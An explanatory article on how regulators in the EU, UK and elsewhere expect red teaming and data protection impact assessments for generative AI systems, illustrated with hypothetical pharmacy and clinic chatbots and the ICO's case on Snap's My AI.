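# Red teaming and data protection impact assessments for generative AI: what regulators expect before and after release

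## What red teaming and impact assessments are, and who asks for them

Red teaming and the data protection impact assessment are two ways to identify how an AI system could harm people before it does. In red teaming, testers attack a system to find weaknesses so that its makers can fix them. In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an organisation sets out in writing how it plans to use personal data, what could go wrong for the people concerned, and what it will do about those risks. Regulators have reason to want both for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. A chatbot takes in whatever its users tell it, and nobody can predict everything it will reply.

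### The vocabulary, with one chatbot

A pharmacy chain might put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about opening hours, over-the-counter medicines and their orders.

The model is the trained network that writes the answers, and a technology company trained it, not the pharmacy. The system is the whole product around the model: the instructions that keep it to pharmacy matters, a filter that blocks some replies, a store of product leaflets, and a tool that looks up orders. Testers need to know which of the two they are attacking, since a model that gives safe answers by itself may reveal a stranger's order once connected to the order database. The company that trains or adapts the model is the developer, and the pharmacy, which uses the system, is the deployer. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market, which is usually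 the developer.

Data protection law classifies the same businesses differently. The pharmacy is the controller because it decides why and how to use personal data. The developer is a processor, acting on the pharmacy's instructions, if it runs the model only to answer the pharmacy's customers. If it also keeps the conversations to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned against treating the two sets of terms as equivalent in its revised guidance on generative AI, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EDPS publishes revised guidance on generative AI and data protection* (2025).

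A customer who asks whether she can drink while taking antidepressants has given the pharmacy special category data, which has extra legal protection. This category includes data on health, sexuality, ethnicity, religion and political views. In the first version of its guidance, from 2024, the EDPS pointed out that personal data can also enter through the training data, through what a model infers, and through its output. It advised institutions whose supplier claims that a system processes no personal data to ask what controls support the claim.

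Suppose the pharmacy's red team makes 400 attempts to get at another customer's order and 12 work, an attack success rate of 3 per cent. The pharmacy then requires customers to log in before the order tool will run. This is a mitigation, a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. The team repeats its attempts and one still works. The danger to customers that remains after the fix is the residual risk, which depends on both the number of successful attacks and how much a leaked order could hurt someone. If the residual risk is still high, the pharmacy must consult the data protection regulator before it starts, which the law calls prior consultation. A regulator that hears the chatbot is coming may also contact the pharmacy unprompted, with no formal investigation open, which is called supervision.

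### Where the practices come from

Red teaming began as a military exercise. In American war games of the early 1960s, the red team played the Soviet side and the blue team the American side. The red team's job was to think like the opponent and beat the plan. In the following decade, the US armed forces applied the idea to computer security, sending "tiger teams" to break into their own machines. Paul Karger and Roger Schell tested Multics for the Air Force in this way, and reported in 1974 that they had got past its defences, even though its designers had taken security unusually seriously.

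Generative AI changed red teaming. A security team looks for a way into a system, whereas the person attacking a chatbot is often an ordinary user who already has access and simply types a request in plain language. A successful attack is also harder to recognise than a break-in, because deciding whether a reply about dosage is dangerous takes judgement and sometimes a pharmacist's expertise. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), published by Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, describes red teaming as an evaluation method that looks for vulnerabilities in AI models. It adds that there is no clear consensus on how to do it, what skills it takes or what it should produce. Many large developers claim to do red teaming "of some form", but that claim alone reveals little about what they did.

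The DPIA grew out of the "privacy impact assessments" that public bodies in Canada, Australia and New Zealand were already writing in the 1990s. In the EU, the 1995 Data Protection Directive required organisations to routinely notify regulators of their processing, which produced a lot of paperwork about harmless activities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), dropped that general duty. Since May 2018, controllers have had to assess risky processing themselves before it starts and keep the result.

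The GDPR contains no formal definition of a DPIA. Article 35 fixes its minimum contents instead:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures the controller plans to take against those risks

The duty to carry out a DPIA applies whenever processing is "likely to result in a high risk" to people, whatever the technology. The UK kept the same wording when it left the EU, in *Section 3 Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation* of the UK GDPR, with the Information Commissioner as the regulator to consult. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since amended the UK GDPR but kept the duty.

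"Rights and freedoms" covers more than confidentiality. The UK regulator, the ICO, describes the risk as the potential for any significant physical, material or non-material harm, and tells controllers to weigh both the likelihood and severity of that harm. For the pharmacy, this includes a customer harmed because the chatbot confused her record with someone else's, as well as one whose order a stranger reads.

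### How they fit together

When the pharmacy's staff write their DPIA, they list what could happen to a customer. The chatbot might show her order to someone else, or infer from her purchases that she is pregnant and mention it on a computer she shares with her family. The staff can reason out how bad each of these would be, but they mostly can't tell how likely each is. The supplier's assurance that the order tool is secure is weak evidence, and the staff's own guess is weaker. A few hundred attempts by a red team give them some evidence of how likely each harm is.

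A DPIA also helps the red team. Testers who have read it know which records are sensitive and which customers a leak would harm most, so they can focus on those instead of on the failures that are easiest to provoke.

Red teaming provides only partial evidence, though. An attack success rate measures how often particular testers succeeded with the methods they thought of, not the chance that a given customer comes to harm, which depends on how many people try and how determined they are. Red teaming also cannot settle whether the pharmacy needs to keep conversations for two years or connect its chatbot to the order database at all. Those are questions of necessity and proportionality, and a system that withstands every test may still use personal data unnecessarily or disproportionately. A red team will also find problems that have little to do with personal data, such as a chatbot that can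 be persuaded to write malicious code.

Article 35 of the GDPR does not require a controller to get its evidence from a red team. Article 32, on security, comes closer because it calls for regular testing of security measures where the risk warrants it, but it does not specify a method.

### Duty, guidance and expectation

The weight of a regulator's request depends on its source. A request backed by a legal duty is binding, so a controller that skips a required DPIA has broken the law and can be fined, even if no customer is harmed.

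Official guidance and codes of practice are not binding in themselves, but the public authorities that issue them tend to measure organisations against them. An organisation that takes a different approach should expect to explain how it reaches the same result. The ICO's *AI and data protection risk toolkit*, a spreadsheet for working through the risks of an AI system, is guidance of this kind. So is the DPIA template that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, put out for consultation in 2026. Controllers must carry out the DPIA but need not use the template, since the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* makes plain that they may use whatever method they prefer.

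Regulators also express weaker, informal expectations in discussion papers, speeches and supervision meetings. Ofcom states that its red teaming paper is not official guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. It would still be unwise for the company to have no answer if Ofcom's staff asked about red teaming.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

The clearest legal requirement for red teaming is in the EU's AI Act, and it applies to few companies. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other businesses can build into their own products. A small group of these count as models "with systemic risk" because their capabilities are advanced enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. Their providers must evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing"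 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Adversarial testing is another name for red teaming, a term the article does not use. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that evaluation should happen particularly before a model first reaches the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent outsiders. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act but do not create duties themselves.

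This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce it a year later. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office used this power on 24 August 2026 to send providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. For models already on the market when the rules took effect, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) by the technology law society SCL.

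Article 55 is brief and could leave a provider unsure what to do in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is meant to provide the practical detail. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security that the European Commission says concerns only a limited number of providers of the most advanced models. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the safety chapter over nine months.

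The code consists of commitments, each broken down into detailed measures. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. Signatories agree to divide the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and to describe the division in a Safety and Security Framework, the company's own account of how it manages such risk. Even this detail left enough doubt that the European Commission published a study on how to interpret the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a checklist.

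Signing the code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more paperwork. Under the AI Act, only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a presumption that whoever follows it complies with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the code creates no such presumption and that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. Until it does, the code is the closest thing to an official account of good testing. Mätzler reads the August requests as a sign that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in some other way.

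An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include the fundamental rights impact assessment, which is related to the DPIA and which some deployers will have to carry out. The amendment lets these deployers refer to their DPIA, or copy in parts of it, where it already covers what the assessment requires. The law firm Cooley stresses that much of the Act is unchanged, including the rules on general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers.

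The same amendment added a ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards when such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". It does not explicitly require testing, but it is hard to see how the provider of an image generator could show that its safeguards are reliable if no one had tried to defeat them.

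### The main laws in December 2026

Outside the AI Act, lawmakers have mostly asked for risk assessment in general terms and left the method to the company, as in the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their red-team results, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That leaves voluntary federal guidance from the standards agency NIST and a growing body of state law. In Asia, governments' approaches range from binding assessments in China to voluntary guides in Japan.

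| Instrument | What it asks for | Of whom | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | DPIA; prior consultation if high risk remains | Controllers | Legal duty, in force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 35 and 36 | The same | Controllers | Legal duty, in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, with records | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Legal duty, in force; enforceable since August 2026, later for older models |
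| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Some deployers of high-risk systems | Legal duty from 2 December 2027 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Detailed practices for meeting Article 55 | Providers that sign | Official code, voluntary, in use |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly assessment of systemic risks; neither practice by name | Very large online platforms and search engines | Legal duty, in force |
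| UK Online Safety Act | Assessments of illegal content and risks to children; neither practice by name | Search services and services where users share content | Legal duty, in force |
| US: NIST's generative AI profile | Red teaming, among many other measures | Any organisation | Official guidance, voluntary |
| US: California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Published framework for assessing catastrophic risk | Large developers of the most advanced models | Legal duty, in force since January 2026 |
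| US: state privacy laws, such as Virginia's and Colorado's | Data protection assessment, similar to a DPIA | Controllers above set thresholds | Legal duty, in force |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law | Impact assessment for sensitive data and automated decisions, among others | Organisations that handle personal data | Legal duty, in force |
| China: interim measures on generative AI | Security assessment | Public services able to sway opinion | Legal duty, in force |
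| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Risk assessment and mitigation | Developers of the largest models | Legal duty, in force since January 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute's red teaming guide | Red teaming | Developers and deployers | Official guidance, voluntary |

Some new proposals would require specific product features rather than more testing. *AI View* (2026), from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a US bill that would impose age checks on companion chatbots and an Indonesian draft rule that would require labels on AI-generated content. A DPIA or a red team exercise, by contrast, is a way of finding out which features a product needs.

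The pharmacy's chatbot handles health data, so the pharmacy must take Article 35 of the GDPR seriously from the start. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to the company that trained the model, and only if that model is among the most advanced. No law in the table explicitly requires the pharmacy to red-team its own chatbot. But the developer tested the model, probably without the pharmacy's order tool attached, and the pharmacy is responsible for assessing how the finished system might affect its customers.

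## Deciding which assessments a system needs, when, and who must do them

Like the pharmacy, many organisations have a duty under one law but not another. The assessments an organisation must do depend on whose data its system will handle, how much computing power was used to train the model, what kind of service the system belongs to and where its users live. Some deadlines fall long before launch.

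### When the GDPR requires a DPIA

Article 35 names three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA:

- large-scale use of special category data or of data on criminal convictions
- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, leading to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

In all other cases, the controller must judge whether a high risk is likely. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017) break this general test into nine criteria. The EDPB, which replaced the working party, later endorsed the guidelines.

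| Criterion | Invented example with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people | An assistant ranks job applicants from their CVs |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A chatbot turns down claims for housing benefit |
| Systematic monitoring | A tool summarises employees' messages for their managers |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Customers tell a bank's chatbot about their debts |
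| Large scale | A developer trains a model on text from much of the web |
| Matching or combining datasets | An assistant searches email, calendars and personnel files together |
| Vulnerable people, including children, patients and employees | A homework helper talks to twelve-year-olds |
| Innovative technology, or a new use of existing technology | A charity tries out a voice agent on its helpline |
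| Processing that decides whether people can use a right, service or contract | A chatbot checks whether a caller qualifies for an account |

Two criteria are usually enough to require a DPIA, and sometimes one is. An online magazine that emails the same digest to a long list of subscribers meets only the criterion on scale, and the working party thinks it probably needs no DPIA. A controller's planned safeguards do not reduce the number of criteria it meets, so a company that intends to delete every conversation after a day still has to carry out the DPIA, where it can explain how much the deletion helps.

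Even a quick review often shows that a generative AI system meets two criteria, those on sensitive data and large scale. Unlike a web form with set fields, a chatbot lets users type anything, so even one with a harmless purpose may collect sensitive data. Large scale is common because one system can serve every visitor to a website. The criterion on innovation is harder to apply now that chatbots are commonplace. But the working party included it because the consequences of a new technology may be unknown, and that can also be true of a familiar chatbot newly connected to company records.

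A controller that meets the criteria but concludes that a high risk is not likely must justify this in writing and record the views of its data protection officer (the person who advises it on compliance), if it has one. When it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the working party recommends doing one. That seems right, because skipping a required DPIA, or doing it incorrectly, can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

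National regulators also publish lists of processing that always needs a DPIA. These lists vary because many authorities have written more specific guidance around their national concerns, as PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?* explains. The UK's list includes innovative technology, such as AI, when it is combined with any other of the nine criteria. Germany's includes AI that steers interactions with people, such as in customer support. A company with customers in several countries therefore has several lists to check.

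The European Commission has proposed replacing the national lists with a single EU-wide scheme. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, the EDPB and the EDPS welcome harmonisation but want the EDPB to be in charge of the scheme. The proposal is part of a second "omnibus" law, separate from the one that amended the AI Act in July. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU institutions would follow. The national lists apply until those negotiations produce a law.

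### Triggers in other laws

**Computing power.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The threshold appears in Article 51, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers commonly estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

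6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵

The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. A company that has planned for this much computing will usually know before training starts. The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

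California's frontier AI law and South Korea's AI Basic Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations. The Californian law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary by the time they release the model. The South Korean law requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

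**Sensitive data in California.** California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, may apply to much smaller businesses. Businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law must now assess the risks before they start certain activities, such as selling personal data, processing sensitive data or using automated technology for significant decisions about people. They have until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that were already under way when the rules took effect.

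The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment covers the people a high-risk system is likely to affect. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must carry one out for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance must also do one. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

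The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), exempts systems already in use when this duty begins on 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private operator could avoid the duty for years by launching a system in November 2027 without changing its design significantly afterwards, but would still need a DPIA if the system met the GDPR's test for one.

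The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. They must also do so before they introduce any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A large social network that adds an image generator therefore cannot safely wait until the next yearly assessment to cover it.

The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar rule for much smaller services. A regulated service must update its assessment of illegal content before it makes a significant change, according to the law firm Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). Katten says the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot itself, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

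The exclusion can produce odd results. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using the Grok chatbot to make sexual images of women and children. It also considered investigating xAI, which developed Grok, but found that it could not because xAI's own Grok service had no user-to-user or search element. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the UK government would look at chatbot regulation separately. Any operator relying on the exclusion should check that it still applies.

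### When one company's model runs inside another's product

The controller is responsible for the DPIA even if a consultant or supplier writes it, so the companies involved first have to establish which of them is the controller. In its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation paper and not final guidance, the UK's ICO decides this separately for each use of personal data, based on who has real influence over why and how the data is used. The companies' contract does not necessarily settle the question.

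When a developer runs a model on its own servers and sells it as an online service, the ICO considers the developer the controller for collecting the training data and training the model, because it makes those decisions alone. When the model processes a customer's data, the developer is a processor if the customer has meaningful control over the main decisions. If not, the two companies may be joint controllers, who have to agree who is responsible for what.

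The ICO believes that many companies call themselves controller and processor when they are joint controllers. A developer's choices of training data, design and safeguards determine much of what a model will do, and a deployer often cannot see or change those choices. A developer could answer that processors have always made technical decisions. The ICO accepts that a processor may choose the hardware, computing resources and security arrangements. The disagreement is over whether the design of a model is a technical detail of this kind or a decision about how people's data is used.

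The deployer is a controller whether or not the developer is a joint controller, because it chose to put its customers' data into the system. It must therefore carry out a DPIA if the processing is likely to be high-risk. Joint control mainly adds to the developer's duties. A joint DPIA should state which company is responsible for each safeguard, so that neither assumes the other has dealt with it.

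A deployer can use its supplier's work, within limits. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of a smart electricity meter manufacturer, whose assessment can inform a utility's own, but the utility must still assess how it will use the meters. With generative AI, a deployer can reasonably take over the supplier's description of the model, its security measures, its known weaknesses and the results of tests on the model alone. The supplier cannot tell the deployer whether it needs the data, how long to keep the conversations, or what happens once the model is connected to the deployer's records. The AI Act allows more reliance on the provider, since deployers carrying out a fundamental rights impact assessment may, in similar cases, rely on the provider's existing assessment.

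Information from suppliers can be hard to get. Under the GDPR, a processor must help the controller with its DPIA. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build systems on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk, so a company that builds on a small open-source model may receive no documentation. A business that buys a finished product is not entitled to it under Article 53 either, because it is not integrating a model into a system. It has to ask the seller, preferably before signing the contract.

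A deployer can also become a provider. The AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A company that changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes it high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Both rules apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2027, when an original provider that refuses to help also risks a fine.

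### Three organisations

A company in France plans to train the 300-billion-parameter model from the calculation above. It will sell access to other businesses and run its own public chatbot. Training will take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is enough for the AI Act's rules on systemic risk to apply but well below the Californian and South Korean thresholds.

The company also needs a DPIA for the training data because it will collect and combine text about millions of people from many sources, some of it sensitive and some about children. The risk remains even though the text is already public, since people may have posted it for quite different purposes. The public chatbot uses different data for a different purpose, so the company writes a separate DPIA for it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the July amendments, the AI Office alone supervises systems that a company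 builds on its own general-purpose model. The company will therefore deal with the AI Office about both the model and the chatbot, and with the French data protection regulator about the DPIAs.

**A clinic adding a booking chatbot.** A private clinic with 40 branches in one EU country, which also treats public patients under contract, wants a chatbot to book, move and cancel appointments. It expects 500,000 conversations a month. The clinic buys access to a model that runs on the developer's servers. The clinic's IT staff build the rest: instructions that keep the chatbot to bookings, a link to the appointment calendar, a filter that passes emergencies to a receptionist, and a store that keeps conversations for 90 days. Patients identify themselves by name and date of birth, then say in their own words why they want to see a doctor.

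The clinic must carry out a DPIA because patients will reveal health data on a large scale, which is one of the cases named in Article 35. The clinic therefore does not need to count criteria, though it would meet at least four. The GDPR sets no number for "large scale", but the Article 29 Working Party tells controllers to consider how many people are affected, how much data there is, how long the processing lasts and how wide an area it covers. A hospital's patient records qualify, while a single doctor's do not. One DPIA can cover all 40 branches if they use the chatbot in the same way.

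Under the AI Act, the clinic is both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, because it built the system and runs it under its own name. Booking appointments is not a high-risk use, so for now the clinic's main duty under the Act is to make clear to patients that they are talking to an AI. If the clinic later let the chatbot decide how urgently to treat emergency patients, that would be a high-risk use under Annex III. Because the clinic provides a public service, it would also need a fundamental rights impact assessment once that duty applies.

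**A firm giving staff a writing assistant.** An engineering firm in the EU buys 600 licences for a finished product that improves emails and reports. It is less clear whether this firm needs a DPIA. If staff paste in only technical text and nobody else can see what they write, the firm may conclude that a high risk is unlikely and record why. If the assistant can search everyone's email, or managers can read what employees ask it, the firm probably needs a DPIA. Employees count as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer, and the working party's examples of cases that probably need a DPIA include a company that monitors its staff's workstations and internet use.

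| Organisation | Before it ... | ... it must | In its role as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | collects the training data | complete a DPIA for the training | controller |
| Developer | has known for two weeks that it will cross the threshold | notify the Commission | model provider |
| Developer | releases the model in the EU | evaluate and attack the model, and prepare documents for customers | model provider |
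| Developer | opens its own chatbot | complete a separate DPIA | controller |
| Clinic | runs a pilot with real patients | complete a DPIA, with the developer's help | controller |
| Clinic | lets patients use the chatbot | make clear that it is an AI | system provider |
| Clinic | adds emergency triage | revise the DPIA; from December 2027, also assess fundamental rights and meet the high-risk rules | controller, deployer and system provider |
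| Engineering firm | gives staff access | decide whether it needs a DPIA, and record the reasons if not | controller |
| Engineering firm | connects staff email or shows managers the logs | complete a DPIA | controller |

### How scoping goes wrong

An assessment may come too late. Suppose the clinic opens the chatbot to patients in March as a "pilot" and plans to write the DPIA in June, when it will know more. The clinic breaks the law in March, because a pilot with real patients already processes personal data. By June it will also have three months of conversations on file and staff who depend on the chatbot, so any recommendation to collect less will meet resistance. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that a DPIA should not be postponed because it may need updating later. The clinic can start the DPIA while parts of the design are undecided and add the details as they are settled.

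Another mistake is to assess the model but not the product. The developer's tests may show that the clinic's model almost never reveals personal data from its training, but they don't cover the clinic's calendar. Anyone who knows a neighbour's name and date of birth could ask the chatbot when "my" next appointment is and learn that it is with an oncologist. The model would be working as intended. The weakness is in how the clinic identifies its patients, which an assessment of the model alone will miss.

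Features added later are easy to overlook because the system already has approval. Six months after launch, the clinic might let patients upload a photo of their referral letter to save typing. The letters contain diagnoses, other doctors' names and sometimes details about relatives. All of this would go to the developer's servers and stay in the clinic's store for 90 days, but the IT staff would see the change as a small convenience. Large companies make the same mistake, as X did when it left Grok out of its risk reports.

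The clinic can guard against this by listing in the DPIA every feature, connection and kind of data the assessment covers. Whoever approves a software release can then check the new version against the list and hold back anything that isn't on it until someone has assessed it.

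## Writing the data protection impact assessment

The clinic with the booking chatbot now has a list of the features, connections and kinds of data that its DPIA must cover. It still has to write the four parts that Article 35(7) requires: a description of the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks, and the measures to address them. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, notes that the law prescribes no format, and Article 35 gives the clinic little idea of how much detail a regulator will accept. The UK's ICO dealt with that question for Snapchat's My AI chatbot after provisionally finding four versions of its DPIA inadequate.

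### The EDPB's template

The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) turns the required contents into a form with fields and tick boxes. The EDPB adopted it on 10 March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June. It says that once the text is final, national regulators will either use it as their only template or keep their own templates compatible with it. It encourages organisations to use the draft in the meantime. No final version had been found by early December 2026.

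Using the template is voluntary but may become mandatory. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* describes a proposed EU regulation that would require the European Commission to adopt a common template and method drawn up by the EDPB. The law firm advises controllers to compare their own forms with the draft now.

The form opens with the companies responsible, the planned launch date and the scope, including anything the controller has left out and why. The rest follows this order:

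- the data, the purposes, and each stage of processing from collection to deletion
- the legal basis, retention periods, data quality and existing safeguards
- necessity and proportionality
- the risks, any further measures and the residual risk
- the advice of the data protection officer and the views of the people affected
- the decision to reject the project, consult the regulator, approve it, or approve it on conditions

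None of the fields in the EDPB's form is specific to generative AI. The form has a row for each item of personal data, for example, but the writer has to realise that a chatbot's stored memories count as one. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines the DPIA with the fundamental rights impact assessment, has separate fields for the AI system and for the lawfulness of using personal data to train it. A controller that prefers the EDPB's form can add similar fields.

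### Snap's first four versions

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023 and launched My AI the next month, according to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). My AI is a chatbot that appears among a user's conversations with friends. It runs on an OpenAI model that Snap accesses over the internet, so Snap is in much the same position as the clinic.

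| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Snap completes its first DPIA |
| 27 February 2023 | My AI opens to subscribers who pay for Snapchat+ |
| 13 April 2023 | Second DPIA |
| 19 April 2023 | My AI opens to all UK users |
| 19 May 2023 | Third DPIA; the ICO formally demands every version |
| 26 May 2023 | Fourth DPIA |
| 23 June 2023 | The ICO tells Snap that it is under investigation |
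| 6 October 2023 | The ICO issues its provisional findings |
| 22 November 2023 | Fifth DPIA |
| 14 December 2023 | Snap puts its case at a hearing |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO issues its final decision |

Snap had a DPIA before it launched My AI. It was also in contact with the ICO, although they first met about My AI the day after its general release. Snap then declined to share the DPIA, which it called a "live document", and the ICO used its formal powers to get it.

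In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found fault with all four parts of Snap's assessment. It found that Snap had not properly described how it used conversations for advertising or how long it kept different kinds of data, and had not considered how generative AI changed what people would tell My AI. The risk assessment was a table of one-word ratings with no reasons. Snap had written that the risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17, but the two versions of the assessment that preceded the launches contained no measures specific to them. This was a large omission because teenagers made up about 35.5 per cent of My AI's average daily users between 1 March and 18 April 2023.

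The ICO proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed that it complied. Snap sent in the fifth DPIA less than seven weeks later.

### Describing what happens to the data

The ICO's guidance divides the description into the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the EDPB's template has fields for all four. "Nature" means how the controller collects, uses, stores and shares the data. "Scope" covers the kinds and amounts of data, the number of people and the geographical area covered. "Context" includes what people expect, any public concerns and how new the technology is.

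A chatbot's data is spread over several places, some of which its users never see.

| Data | What to describe | In the clinic's DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What people can type, say or upload, and who receives it | Patients give their name, date of birth and reason for the visit; the developer's servers receive all three |
| Chat history | How many earlier messages accompany a new one, and how long the controller keeps them | The current conversation accompanies each message; the clinic keeps it for 90 days |
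| Stored memories | What the system records about a user for later conversations, and whether the user can see and delete it | None; each conversation starts afresh |
| Retrieved documents | Which records the system can search, and whose permission it needs | The appointment calendar, once a patient has given a name and date of birth |
| Training data | Where it came from, and whether new conversations will be added to it | The developer's account of its sources; a contract term against training on patients' conversations |
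| Outputs about third parties | What the system may tell users about other people, and how those people can have errors corrected | Replies about doctors, and about relatives for whom a patient books |

A good way to fill in the table is to follow one message. For example, a patient might write that she needs to move her oncology appointment and that her husband must not find out.

1. The clinic's server receives the message and stores a copy.
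2. The server adds the clinic's instructions, the conversation so far and the matching calendar entry.
3. It sends the whole package to the developer, whose model writes a reply.
4. The clinic's filter checks whether the case is an emergency that should go to a receptionist.
5. The patient reads the reply, and the clinic stores that too.

The patient wrote one sentence, but the developer has received her name, date of birth, approximate diagnosis and a fact about her marriage. The clinic's description must state whether the developer keeps any of this, for how long, and which clinic staff can read the stored copy. The EDPB recommends including a diagram of these data flows with the written account.

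Snap's fifth DPIA contained a step-by-step account of this kind, with separate versions for text replies to text, text replies to pictures and picture replies to pictures. Snap listed what it sent to OpenAI: recent messages, the personality the user had given My AI, stored "memories" of earlier conversations, the user's age group, and a location no more precise than a city or region. When a message suggested the user might want to buy something, Snap also sent the message, the reply, some technical data and an identifier to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement. Snap's terms prohibited Microsoft from using the data to build profiles.

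The new version also gave retention periods. Snap kept text conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account, and the technical data attached to each message for 180 days. The ICO considered that Snap could not have assessed the risks without settling these periods, since they determine how much data could leak. According to the new version, a limited number of employees could read conversations, each with temporary and logged access.

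On scope, Snap replaced a vague reference to its users with daily and monthly numbers, and acknowledged that users might enter many kinds of special category data and would write about other people. On context, it discussed public concern about generative AI and how new the technology was. The description also settled who was responsible. The ICO had provisionally treated Snap's UK subsidiary as a second controller, but dropped this after Snap explained that the subsidiary only resold the service and made none of the decisions.

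A developer may also need to describe text it has collected about people who have never heard of it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation version adopted in July, cover text that companies copy automatically from websites. They recommend an inventory of the data, reliable sources, and a date on each item so that the developer can tell when a fact about someone may be out of date. The developer must normally tell people that it has their data, but may not have to inform each person individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

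### Whether the system needs the data

The EDPB's template requires evidence that the processing is necessary, meaning that it will achieve its purpose and that a less intrusive method would not. If the processing is necessary, it must then be proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify its effects on people.

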